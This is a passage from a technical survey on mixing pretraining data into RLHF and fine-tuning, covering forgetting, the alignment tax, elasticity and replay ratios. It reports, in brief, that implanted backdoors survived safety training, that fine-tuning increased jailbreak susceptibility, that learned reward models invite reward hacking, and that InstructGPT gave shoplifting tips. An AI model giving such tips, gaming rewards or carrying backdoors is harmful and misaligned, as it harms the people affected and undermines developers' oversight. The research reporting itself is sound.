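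### Who adopted it, and in what form

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic reported that its larger models did not need the mix. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), small models scored much worse after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot ones. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), notes that Anthropic did this without pretraining gradients. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since plain PPO reduced the performance of even the largest InstructGPT model. The two companies also used different prompts, reward models and benchmarks.

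Alibaba used pretraining gradients for its Qwen models. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), a KL penalty was enough to prevent losses on common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics. The Qwen team limited this finding to one particular reward model, and OpenAI had found a KL penalty insufficient for reading comprehension. Alibaba also found that the mix needed far more pretraining data than PPO data to work. Too large a coefficient on the pretraining gradients interfered with alignment, and too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax.

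By contrast, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on another Chinese model family, describes a pretraining loss with a coefficient of 0.5 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. If InternLM2's and InstructGPT's developers both counted examples, InternLM2's ratio of pretraining to PPO data is a sixteenth of InstructGPT's. By the Qwen team's account, that much pretraining data would be too little to have much effect.

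Other teams kept the name of the pretraining term but changed its data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has a "PTX" loss with its own coefficient, but computes it on Stanford's Alpaca instruction data because the pretraining data was not accessible. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses its supervised dataset for the same reason. This replays the instruction-tuning stage instead of pretraining, so it doesn't directly protect general knowledge or a rarely used language. Readers who find a "ptx" coefficient in an RLHF codebase therefore have to check which dataset it uses.

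*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) uses supervised examples rather than pretraining text. When a user asked who it was, the model correctly called itself ChatGLM after instruction tuning, but "an AI assistant" after RLHF. The developers added a next-token loss on a small number of human-written responses for specific tasks, alongside the KL penalty. Pretraining text would have been the wrong remedy, since the model learned its name during instruction tuning.

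The objective printed in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a widely used open-source RLHF framework, contains a reward and a KL penalty but no pretraining term, although the framework's code may offer options that the paper omits. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a modified version of the open-source verl library, and its PPO settings include a KL coefficient of 0.001 but no pretraining coefficient.

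Lambert observes that methods of limiting drift other than the KL penalty tend to appear in one generation of a model and disappear in the next. His textbook cites only InstructGPT for pretraining gradients, and his accompanying lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, groups them with techniques that are mostly "scaffolding".

Some recent recipes have also dropped the KL penalty, including those Lambert cites for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. When he and his colleagues trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. Developers of such agents now worry more about differences between the model that generated the responses and the model being updated. Limiting those differences keeps training stable but doesn't train the model to retain old skills.

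### Why developers may have stopped using it

No published ablation seems to explain the decline of the pretraining mix. On the Hugging Face site, BramVanroy asked whether anyone had retested InstructGPT's use of 10% pretraining data in supervised fine-tuning. One person replied that they could think of no public ablations, and that the mix had probably become less important for chat models, which developers judge more by human ratings than by academic benchmarks. That guess covers only the supervised stage. The evidence for the likely reasons the mix declined in reinforcement learning is indirect.

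The most obvious reason to drop the mix is its overhead. It doubled InstructGPT's training time, and Lin and colleagues also mention the added code complexity. But if eight pretraining examples take as long as one episode, InternLM2's half an example per episode would add only about 6% to training time. Reasoning models also generate much longer responses than InstructGPT did, so each pretraining example adds proportionally less time. Overhead may explain why developers avoided OpenAI's ratio, but not why they would abandon the method altogether.

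Lack of access to the pretraining data is the best-documented obstacle to the mix, since *Safe RLHF* and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* both name it. It applies to academic groups and companies that start from someone else's base model. Alibaba and other developers that pretrain their own models have the data, so they must have had other reasons if they dropped the mix.

Changes in benchmarks could have hidden the problem, because a team that no longer runs the few-shot reading and translation tests OpenAI relied on would not notice a drop on them. This would explain why developers stopped looking for the loss, but it doesn't show that the loss went away. The *CapTrack* results on multilingual robustness suggest that standard tests can still miss large changes.

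Smaller learning rates probably reduced the damage. OpenAI's plain PPO runs diverged at rates above about $8\times10^{-6}$. Zheng and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used $3\times10^{-7}$, and the 2026 verl run used $10^{-6}$. With the usual optimisers, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The verl run made about 420 updates, so if each update was a single step, a weight could move by around 0.0004 in total. InstructGPT's 4,000 updates at $8\times10^{-6}$ would allow 0.032, about 75 times as much. Small steps are not a complete remedy, because Zheng and colleagues still saw C-Eval scores fall and the OpenLLaMA model still forgot under PPO at $10^{-6}$.

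The most persuasive explanation is that newer reinforcement learning leaves less damage to repair. *Retaining by Doing* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning mainly to training on the model's own responses. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad responses, but Lambert's lecture reports that an ablation by Shenfeld and colleagues found no discernible effect from this. The lecture also cites a visual navigation test in which the rules changed after training, from compass directions to left and right. Accuracy under the new rules was 80.8% before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

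But InstructGPT's PPO also trained on the model's own responses, and the model still forgot a great deal. The important change may therefore be the reward, since rewards from checking answers are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. If so, the pretraining mix would be less necessary in reasoning training. We can conclude little from this about RLHF with a learned reward model, where the 2023 experiments on OpenLLaMA and the Chinese model both found an alignment tax.

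## Does replaying pretraining data weaken or undo alignment?

Developers may also have avoided the pretraining mix because it could weaken alignment training. Raw web text contains insults, stereotypes and popular misconceptions, and the next-token loss raises the probability of whatever the text contains. TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. If pages in the pretraining data say that it can, replaying them makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, even if the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

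The opposing argument is that instructions and web documents are different contexts. A model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so it can learn to answer a customer accurately and to continue a forum post in the forum's style. PPO-ptx rewards the model for its responses to customers' prompts and applies the next-token loss to web documents, and a network with enough capacity could do well on both. Marek and colleagues' small model kept four arithmetic tasks apart in this way because each problem began with the name of its task. Web documents are harder to tell apart from instructions, because many pages consist of questions and answers and the model has to infer from the text alone whether it is continuing a page or helping a user.

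### InstructGPT's scores with and without the mix

The table gives the truthfulness, bias and toxicity scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for 175-billion-parameter models trained with the mix (PPO-ptx) and without it (PPO). TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and its score is the share of answers that a trained classifier judges true. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a name associated with one ethnic group. Its score is the entropy, in bits, of how the model divides probability between the two sentences, so 1 means no preference. For toxicity, the model continues 5,000 sentence openings and an automatic tool rates the continuations from 0 to 1.

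| Test (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, solved examples in the prompt | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, instruction to be careful | 57.0% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA, examples and instruction | 43.8% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, instruction to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
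| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |

Mixing in pretraining data barely changed human preferences, OpenAI's main measure. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. On tasks that supply a text to work from, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses and GPT-3 in 41%, so that part of the gain in truthfulness remained. But these prompts came from the same source as the reinforcement learning prompts, and the reward acts most directly on prompts of that kind, so damage would be least likely to appear there. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which mostly aren't phrased as instructions, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

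The clearest evidence of harm comes from TruthfulQA. The share of true answers fell when OpenAI mixed pretraining data into PPO, at all three model sizes and with all three kinds of prompt. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with solved examples in the prompt, it fell from 54.6% to 29.7%, below the 31.2% of a GPT-3 model of the same size. Human judges rated the model trained with the mix slightly less truthful than GPT-3. With the same prompt, the mix removed 30% of PPO's gain in the 6-billion-parameter model and only 9% in the largest. A larger network may be better at keeping the two contexts apart, although the largest model still lost two thirds of the gain when the prompt contained both the examples and the instruction.

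Part of the drop in truthfulness came from the model evading fewer questions. The instruction tells the model to reply that it has no comment unless it is certain, and the classifier counts that reply as true but uninformative. With the instruction alone, the mix lowered the largest model's share of true answers from 87.9% to 81.5% but raised the share that were both true and informative from 38.2% to 49.4%. A user might well prefer the model trained with the mix. Less evasion cannot explain the drop with both the examples and the instruction, because the share of answers that were both true and informative also fell, from 58.8% to 31.5%.

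Each score also comes from a single model. OpenAI scanned several learning rates and kept the versions that people rated highest, so the PPO and PPO-ptx models may differ in more than the pretraining mix. With 817 questions, the fall from 75.5% to 71.2% is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence by itself. The fall from 94.4% to 61.0% is far too large to be noise from the choice of questions.

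The bias scores fit the argument about contexts much better. When the model saw a bare sentence with no instruction, which looks like web text, mixing in pretraining data returned CrowS-Pairs entropy almost exactly to GPT-3's level at all three model sizes. With an instruction to be respectful, entropy stayed close to the PPO model's level and well below GPT-3's, so the effect of alignment training mostly remained.

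The return to 0.413 does not show whether the model became more or less fair, because entropy measures how strongly the model prefers one sentence but not which one. A model that always favoured the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always favoured the stereotype. The shift is also small, from a split of about 94 to 6 between the two sentences (entropy 0.326) to about 92 to 8 (entropy 0.413).

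Mixing in pretraining data hardly changed toxicity, but PPO alone had hardly reduced it without an instruction, so the mix had little to undo. When instructed to be respectful, both PPO and PPO-ptx, the version with the mix, were less toxic than GPT-3. When told to be biased and offensive, both were much more toxic than GPT-3 (0.427 for PPO and 0.400 for PPO-ptx, against 0.285), because they had learned to follow instructions. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm during training, and InstructGPT would give tips on stealing from a grocery store. Its scores therefore don't show whether a pretraining mix would weaken the refusals that developers now train into their models.

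### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

A more general form of the worry is that a model returns towards its pretraining whenever later training disturbs it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this property elasticity and compare it to a pair of springs. They treat a language model as a program for compressing its training data, since good prediction and good compression are equivalent, and derive a rule of the form

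$$|D_i|\cdot \Delta\mathrm{KL}_i \approx \text{constant}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta\mathrm{KL}_i$ is how much further from it the model's distribution moves when someone adds a little unrelated training data. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, a disturbance should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as much.

The derivation assumes a model that fits all its datasets at once, each in proportion to its size. Real training happens in stages, and the most recent data has far more influence than its share of the total would imply. Learning the twos made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget the ones, even though the two sets were the same size. The rule is therefore better evidence about the result of joint training than about the result of a short fine-tuning run.

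Ji and colleagues also tested whether models resist alignment. They instruction-tuned Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters and saved each one at three points, then trained later versions on responses from earlier ones, and earlier versions on responses from later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the margins ranged from clear (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). There may be a simpler explanation than resistance, since the later version had already passed through the earlier one's state during training, which might make the earlier responses easier to reproduce.

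In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, as if the models had reached their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion).

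Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that the rebound happens but explain it differently. In their analysis, how fast a model loses a behaviour depends on how narrow the behaviour is. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

$$F_{\mathrm{rebound}} = -\,\pi^{+}\sum_i \big(\tilde\pi^{+}_i\big)^2 \;+\; \pi^{-}\sum_j \big(\tilde\pi^{-}_j\big)^2$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned response, and $\pi^{-}$ is the probability that it does not. $\tilde\pi^{+}$ and $\tilde\pi^{-}$ are its next-token probabilities within each kind of response. The sum of squares is 1 if every aligned response uses the same next token, and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. For a model that responds safely 90% of the time, the backward force would be 0.9 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, before counting the smaller second term.

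They tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed refusal to responses in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data was the harmless Alpaca instruction set. When models were first trained on misaligned responses, a few steps of training on benign data removed most of the misalignment. A pull towards the pretrained model would also produce this second result, so it does not distinguish between the theories.

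A third result is harder to explain by a pull towards pretraining alone. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe responses, then reversed the training until its measured safety returned to its starting level. Even then, the network can retain effects of the training. In one run, the model still gave each token of the safe responses about 40% more probability on average than it had before any safety training (an average log probability of −1.041, compared with −1.376). Models that had received more of the original training also relearned safe behaviour faster.

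None of these experiments used raw pretraining text as the later data, so they are only indirect evidence about mixing it into alignment training. The full version of Huang and colleagues' formula suggests that any harm from replay depends on how similar the training text is to the prompt on which alignment is tested. The formula multiplies both the rebound force and the pull of the new data by a measure of that similarity. If the network processes a web page very differently from a harmful request, training on the page should barely change its response to the request. This is the argument about contexts in mathematical form. But Huang and colleagues derived the formula for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they could not measure the forces directly in a large model.

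Other findings support the role of similarity. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models became more open to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) when later training data resembled the safety data than when it didn't, even if the later data was harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples on a safety-trained model. Harmful responses increased little at first, then quickly, then levelled off. If similarity matters, Alpaca would be more dangerous as later data than web pages because it consists of instructions.

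Backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, are an exception to elasticity. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that deliberately implanted backdoors have survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, and cites this as evidence that alignment is shallow. It is also evidence that models do not always revert to their earlier behaviour. Ordinary later training seldom includes the trigger, so it rarely trains the model to respond to it differently.

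Gradient size also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elasticity theory to individual examples and argues that those an aligned model predicts worst are the most likely to trigger a reversion. By this standard, replayed pretraining text should be among the least disruptive data, since the model has already learned to predict it.

### When pretraining text is the only training data

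Continued pretraining is an extreme case of the mix, with no alignment signal to push back. Developers use it to add a language or a specialist field to an existing model, and they have learned not to run it on the aligned version without some repair. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that an instruction-tuned model forgot how to follow instructions when its developers resumed pretraining. It recommends pretraining the base model instead, then adding back the difference that instruction tuning had made to the weights:

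$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{continued}} + (\theta_{\mathrm{instruct}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Developers still use this shortcut. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes models that learned Cantonese and facts about Hong Kong through continued pretraining and got their chat behaviour from the weight difference alone. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.18% higher than the official chat model that supplied the difference. A larger one, built on Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 2.55% lower, mostly because it did worse on an English test of academic knowledge.

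Another option is to train the aligned model anyway and then blend its weights with those of its earlier version. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) did this to retain the model's instruction skills. In *Thomson* (2026), blending the weights back towards those from before continued pretraining recovered most of the general capability lost during that training. After the final post-training, models trained with lower learning rates, shorter runs or LoRA were no better in the target field or in general ability than a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

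The damage in these cases is probably greater than replay would cause. The text was new to the models, so its gradient was larger, and nothing in the training rewarded good responses. In PPO-ptx, every update includes a reward gradient that counteracts any loss of reward, so the outcome depends on the balance between the reward and pretraining gradients. That would explain why the Qwen team found that a large pretraining coefficient interfered with alignment.

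### Pretraining text mixed into narrow fine-tuning

An experiment on false beliefs comes closer to directly testing what replay removes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models with deliberately odd properties. They trained some to believe false facts, for example about baking cakes, and took the rest from other researchers. They compared each model's activations before and after finetuning, on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences revealed the subject of the finetuning. When the team added them back into the model at greater strength, it began to write about that subject in response to unrelated prompts.

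They attribute this to overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. Removing this bias improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of three small models, so a next-token loss on replayed web text would penalise it.

To test this, they kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of C4, a public collection of web text. Even 4,000 samples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, an AI agent given the activation differences could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. The false beliefs survived fairly well in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B, but weakened considerably in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces had vanished with only 4,000 samples.

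The experiment used a false fact about cakes rather than a human preference, and its models had about a billion parameters, but the result resembles the CrowS-Pairs scores. Replay mainly removes effects of fine-tuning that have spread into unrelated text, and it sometimes removes part of the intended behaviour too. Developers would want a habit such as the model calling itself by the right name to stay within conversations, but they would want truthfulness to carry over to documents as well. Mixing in pretraining data works against that carryover.

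### Filtering, labelling or rewriting the replayed text

The simplest remedy is to remove harmful text from the replayed data, which Ouyang and colleagues suggested but did not test. Filtering a whole pretraining corpus shrinks the supply of text, and attempts to remove toxic language can make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups. These problems should be smaller for replay. InstructGPT's mix used about 2 million examples, so a developer who discarded a tenth of the candidates could easily draw more. The model would also have already learned from the discarded text during pretraining, although replay would not protect anything it had learned only from that text.

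However, a toxicity filter would not have prevented InstructGPT's drop on TruthfulQA. Popular misconceptions appear in polite, well-written pages, so removing them requires a classifier that can recognise false statements. Even that classifier would not help if the drop came from replay restoring the model's tendency to continue a page, rather than from the false statements themselves.

Labelling keeps the bad text in the training data but marks it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. In use, the model always starts from the "good" marker. It can learn facts and vocabulary from the bad sentences while associating their style with a marker it never sees in use. The method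 thus creates the separate contexts that defenders of the mix assume already exist.

The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Labelling also gave the best balance between low toxicity and similarity to GPT-3's predictions, which the researchers used as a rough measure of ability. Filtering beat labelling on only one of three tasks, writing Python code in the standard style. The toxicity figures probably overstate the benefit of labelling a little, because the classifier that supplied the toxicity labels also scored the results.

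Labelling only the replayed text would probably achieve less than labelling throughout pretraining. When Korbak and colleagues used labels only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens of training, offensive text fell much less than when they used labels throughout. A developer who starts labelling during RLHF would also be training a model that has already learned from the unlabelled web.

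A third option is to rewrite the data. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model trained on rewritten continuations of web passages instead of the originals did better than the ordinary model on safety tests but no better on overall quality. For replay, rewriting has a drawback that filtering lacks, because text in another model's style may no longer represent the data the mix is supposed to preserve.

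Making the pretraining data safer from the start might reduce the problem because, if elasticity theory is right, the model would have less bad behaviour to return to. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) gives some support for this. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the success rate of attacks nearly quadrupled for models with standard pretraining but barely changed for models with safety built into pretraining. The loss in capability appears modest. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested a related method, average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. A developer with such a model could replay its original data with less risk, but this doesn't help anyone who starts from a base model trained on the ordinary web.

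## How much earlier data does each new fine-tuning stage need?

Replay lengthens training and can undo some of what alignment training taught, so developers want to use only as much as the model needs to keep its old skills. Published amounts range from under 1% to more than half of the training data. Much of that variation exists because researchers measure replay in three different ways.

### Shares, rates and weights

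As defined earlier, $r$ is the replay fraction and $\lambda$ is the weight on the replay loss. The per-task rate $\tau$ is the share of each earlier dataset that developers keep and mix in.

Converting a share into a weight takes one line of algebra. The average loss over a mixture with share $r$ is

$$(1-r)\,L_{\mathrm{new}} + r\,L_{\mathrm{replay}} = (1-r)\Big[L_{\mathrm{new}}+\frac{r}{1-r}\,L_{\mathrm{replay}}\Big]$$

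The factor outside the brackets rescales the whole loss without moving its minimum, so a share of $r$ acts like a weight of $r/(1-r)$. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same conversion in *Replay on Demand*, on the condition that training has converged. A run that stops before then can reach a different solution, because the share also determines how much new data the model sees. With a separate loss coefficient, such as InstructGPT's 27.8, the share no longer determines the weight.

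The table also gives the cost in training steps, which rise by the factor $1/(1-r)$ if the developer keeps all the new data.

| Replay share | Equivalent weight | Steps, keeping all the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01× |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11× |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.33× |
| 50% | 1 | 2× |
| 90% | 9 | 10× |

The same 500 old examples could appear in a paper as 9%, 10% or 1% replay. If a developer adds them to 5,000 new examples, the share is 500/5,500, or 9.1%, the weight is 0.1, and training takes 1.1 times as many steps. If they replace 500 of the new examples instead, the share is 10% and training takes no longer, but the model sees only 4,500 new examples. The per-task rate is 10% if the old examples came from a single earlier task with 5,000 examples, and 1% if they came from ten such tasks.

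The share of replay also depends on whether it is counted in examples or tokens. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Replay made up 22% of the examples but just under 10% of the tokens, because the terminal transcripts averaged about 20,000 tokens each. However, the training length was 2,048 tokens, and if the code cut off longer examples there, replay's share of the tokens would rise to roughly 30%. Anyone who copies the 22% should first check how long their own examples are.

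A fixed per-task rate has a further consequence. If every task has $n$ examples, then at the $k$-th task the buffer holds $(k-1)\tau n$ of them, and the replay share is

$$r_k=\frac{(k-1)\,\tau}{1+(k-1)\,\tau}$$

If tasks are the same size and each new stage replays 1% of the data from every earlier task, replay makes up about 1% of the mixture for the second task, 8% for the tenth and half for the 101st. The total number of examples replayed across all stages grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Developers can avoid this by fixing the buffer size, but then each old task gets a smaller share of the buffer with every new task.

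### What 1% of each task preserved

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) made small amounts of replay popular with *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They started from the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, a model that other researchers had instruction-tuned on 50 datasets. They treated each dataset as having 100,000 examples, repeating examples in smaller ones, so a 1% replay rate meant 1,000 examples per dataset. They also tested the model on 12 datasets never used for training or replay. These zero-shot tests covered other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

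In the first experiment, the model learned one new task (simplifying text, writing headlines that contain a given word, or writing haiku) with per-task replay rates of 0, 0.25% and 1%. The rate did not visibly affect how well it learned the new task. Without replay, its performance on the zero-shot tests collapsed. Performance stayed almost stable at 0.25% and flat at 1%.

They then taught the model eight new tasks in a row at a 1% replay rate, adding 1% of each finished task's data to the buffer. At the end of the sequence, the 11-billion-parameter model averaged 99.8% of the best scores it reached when trained on each task alone, and the smaller model averaged 98.0%. The larger model's accuracy on the zero-shot tests fell from 65.6% to 64.4%, and the smaller model's fell from 48.2% to 46.6%. Performance on some tasks fell more. For example, the smaller model obeyed the constraint on 81.0%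 of headlines when trained on that task alone, but on 77.5% after the whole sequence.

The 1% in these results is a per-task rate, although they are usually summarized as "1% is enough". If the buffer held 1,000 examples from each of the 50 original datasets, as the paper's formula implies, it contained 50,000 examples alongside 100,000 new ones. Replay then made up a third of the training data, and training took 1.5 times as many steps as it would have on the new data alone. At the 0.25% rate, replay would make up 11%.

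In *SEE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) test small shares more cleanly, because their model started with no earlier tasks in the buffer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on tasks with 2,000 examples each and scored its answers out of 100 by overlap with reference answers. A rate of 1% meant 20 examples per earlier task.

| Llama-2-7B, average score at the end | No replay | 1% of each task | 10% of each task | All tasks at once |
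|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks (mean of three orders) | 19.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| 10 tasks | 17.3 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 64.7 |

Nearly all the benefit of replay came from the first 20 examples per task. Going from 20 to 200, a 10% rate, added less than a point and still left the model about three points below one trained on all the data together. That small gain required much more old data. By the tenth task, the 10% rate meant replaying 1,800 old examples alongside 2,000 new ones, or 47% of the training mix.

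Both experiments mostly measured performance on the tasks in the sequence, or tasks like them, rather than broad knowledge. Luo and colleagues trained other models on five of Scialom's eight new tasks without replay, which caused the steep falls in academic knowledge described earlier. Forgetting grew with model size. Averaged over the sequence, BLOOMZ lost 9.5% of its knowledge score at 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4% at 7.1 billion. These results don't show that larger models need more replay, because the smallest model started at 27.2%, barely above guessing, and so had almost nothing to lose. Every size finished between 23.8% and 25.6%.

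Wang and colleagues come closest to testing how replay affects academic knowledge, since Luo and colleagues did not test replay and Scialom and colleagues did not test academic knowledge. After ten tasks with replay, Wang and colleagues' model still scored lower on academic knowledge than the original Llama. That is unsurprising, since the buffer held only examples of the ten tasks.

One of Luo and colleagues' comparisons suggests that earlier training affects how much protection a model needs. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7b after general instruction tuning, scored 29.9% on the knowledge test after the five tasks, while plain LLaMA-7b fell to 24.1%. Alpaca had started two points higher, but its reading comprehension also declined far less.

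### Restoring a skill with a few hundred examples

A share of earlier data well below 1% can be useful when the skill at risk is narrow. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on about 110,000 worked school mathematics problems, 20,000 coding examples and 86,000 general chatbot conversations. Training on all the data at once preserved mathematical ability but produced the worst conversations, as rated by GPT-4. Training on mathematics and code first and conversations second produced better conversations, but the models lost much of their mathematical ability.

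The proposed remedy, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, keeps the first stage and adds a fraction $k$ of the mathematics and code data to the second. With $k=1/256$, the second stage contains 430 mathematics examples, 78 coding examples and 86,060 conversations, so replayed data makes up 0.6% of it.

| Accuracy on school mathematics | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 47.5% | 50.9% | 56.7% |
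| Two stages, no replay | 32.6% | 40.5% | 44.2% |
| Two stages, $k=1/256$ | 41.9% | 46.5% | 56.4% |

The 508 examples recovered about 60% of the math performance lost relative to training on everything at once in the two smaller models, and 97% in the largest. Conversation ratings also rose slightly at all three sizes. The coding results are much weaker evidence. The test has only 164 problems, so the 33-billion-parameter model's gain from 24.4% to 25.0% amounts to one more problem solved.

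Raising the replay fraction $k$ from 1/256 to 1/4 tended to improve mathematics and code but worsened conversation, which declined further beyond 1/4. Dong and colleagues conclude that developers have to tune $k$ according to which ability they value more.

Separate experiments held the amount of one kind of data fixed and varied the amount of the other. Mathematics and conversation scores hardly moved, so the number of examples of a skill mattered, while their share of the mixture mattered little. Code was the exception, probably because the conversations also contained code in a different style. These experiments tested learning several skills together, not replay, but if the result also holds for replay, a developer who doubles the new data may not need to double the old.

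*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) also tested a small share of earlier data, in this case on a fragile skill. It trained a reasoning adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, on the same solutions repeatedly. The resulting model suffered an extra loss of 13.1 points in later training. When 6.25% of each batch came from the model's own earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had predicted that replay would at least halve the damage.

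### Long training runs and larger models

When the new material runs to billions of tokens and the aim is to protect everything a model learned in pretraining, the useful replay shares are much larger. Thede and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *CapTrack*, continued the pretraining of Nemotron and Qwen models on about 12 billion tokens, mixing legal or German text with replayed general pretraining data. They compared several fixed replay shares at the same total number of tokens, so more replay meant less new text. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability, with the replay share in brackets.

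| Model and new text | No replay | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 12.2 | 6.7 (10%) | 5.5 (20%) | 3.6 (50%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B, legal | 14.7 | 7.0 (10%) | 5.5 (20%) | 3.7 (50%) |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 9.6 | 6.7 (17%) | 4.9 (32%) | 2.9 (65%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 10.8 | 5.2 (17%) | 3.9 (32%) | 2.9 (65%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B, German | 19.7 | 9.0 (17%) | 7.9 (32%) | 6.7 (65%) |

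In the legal runs, 10% replay prevented about half of the forgetting, and raising the share to 50% prevented only about another quarter. No share prevented all of it. On legal text, Nemotron's loss fell from 1.492 to 0.972 without replay and to 0.970 with 20% replay, so 20% replay did not measurably reduce new learning. With 50% replay, the loss fell to 0.992, about 4% less improvement than without replay. On German, 65% replay reduced the improvement by about 12%. Developers can recover most of the lost improvement by training for longer, but the fixed-share runs needed up to 2.27 times as many tokens to converge.

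These results allow a rough check on whether a proportion carries over between models. Thede and colleagues trained five models on German with a 32% replay share, including a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen. Replay prevented 49% to 64% of the accuracy loss in each model, with no clear trend by size. The remaining loss varied much more, from 2.3 points in the largest Nemotron to 7.9 in the smallest Qwen. The same share therefore had a similar relative effect across models, but to keep forgetting below a fixed level, a developer would need different shares for different models. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not try other fixed shares on the two largest models.

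A constant share may be a poor choice. Thede and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chooses old and new examples for each batch by score. It scores a new example by how much the model could still learn from it, and an old one by how much its loss has risen since training began. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so the batches contain almost no replay. The share then grows, reaching 19–32% towards the end and averaging 16–24% over a run. On legal text with Nemotron, this method lost 4.9 points of accuracy at an average share of 21%, compared with 5.5 for a fixed 20%. With Qwen 9B on German, it did slightly worse than a fixed share of about the same size, losing 6.1 points against 5.2. Qwen's pretraining data was unavailable, so the algorithm measured forgetting on another developer's data.

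*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) tested replaying conversations at shares of 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50% while teaching technical text to a 42-million-parameter Spanish cybersecurity model. Conversational ability reached its maximum only at 25%. Scores below that share did not rise steadily, and the sweep used one seed, so the threshold is approximate.

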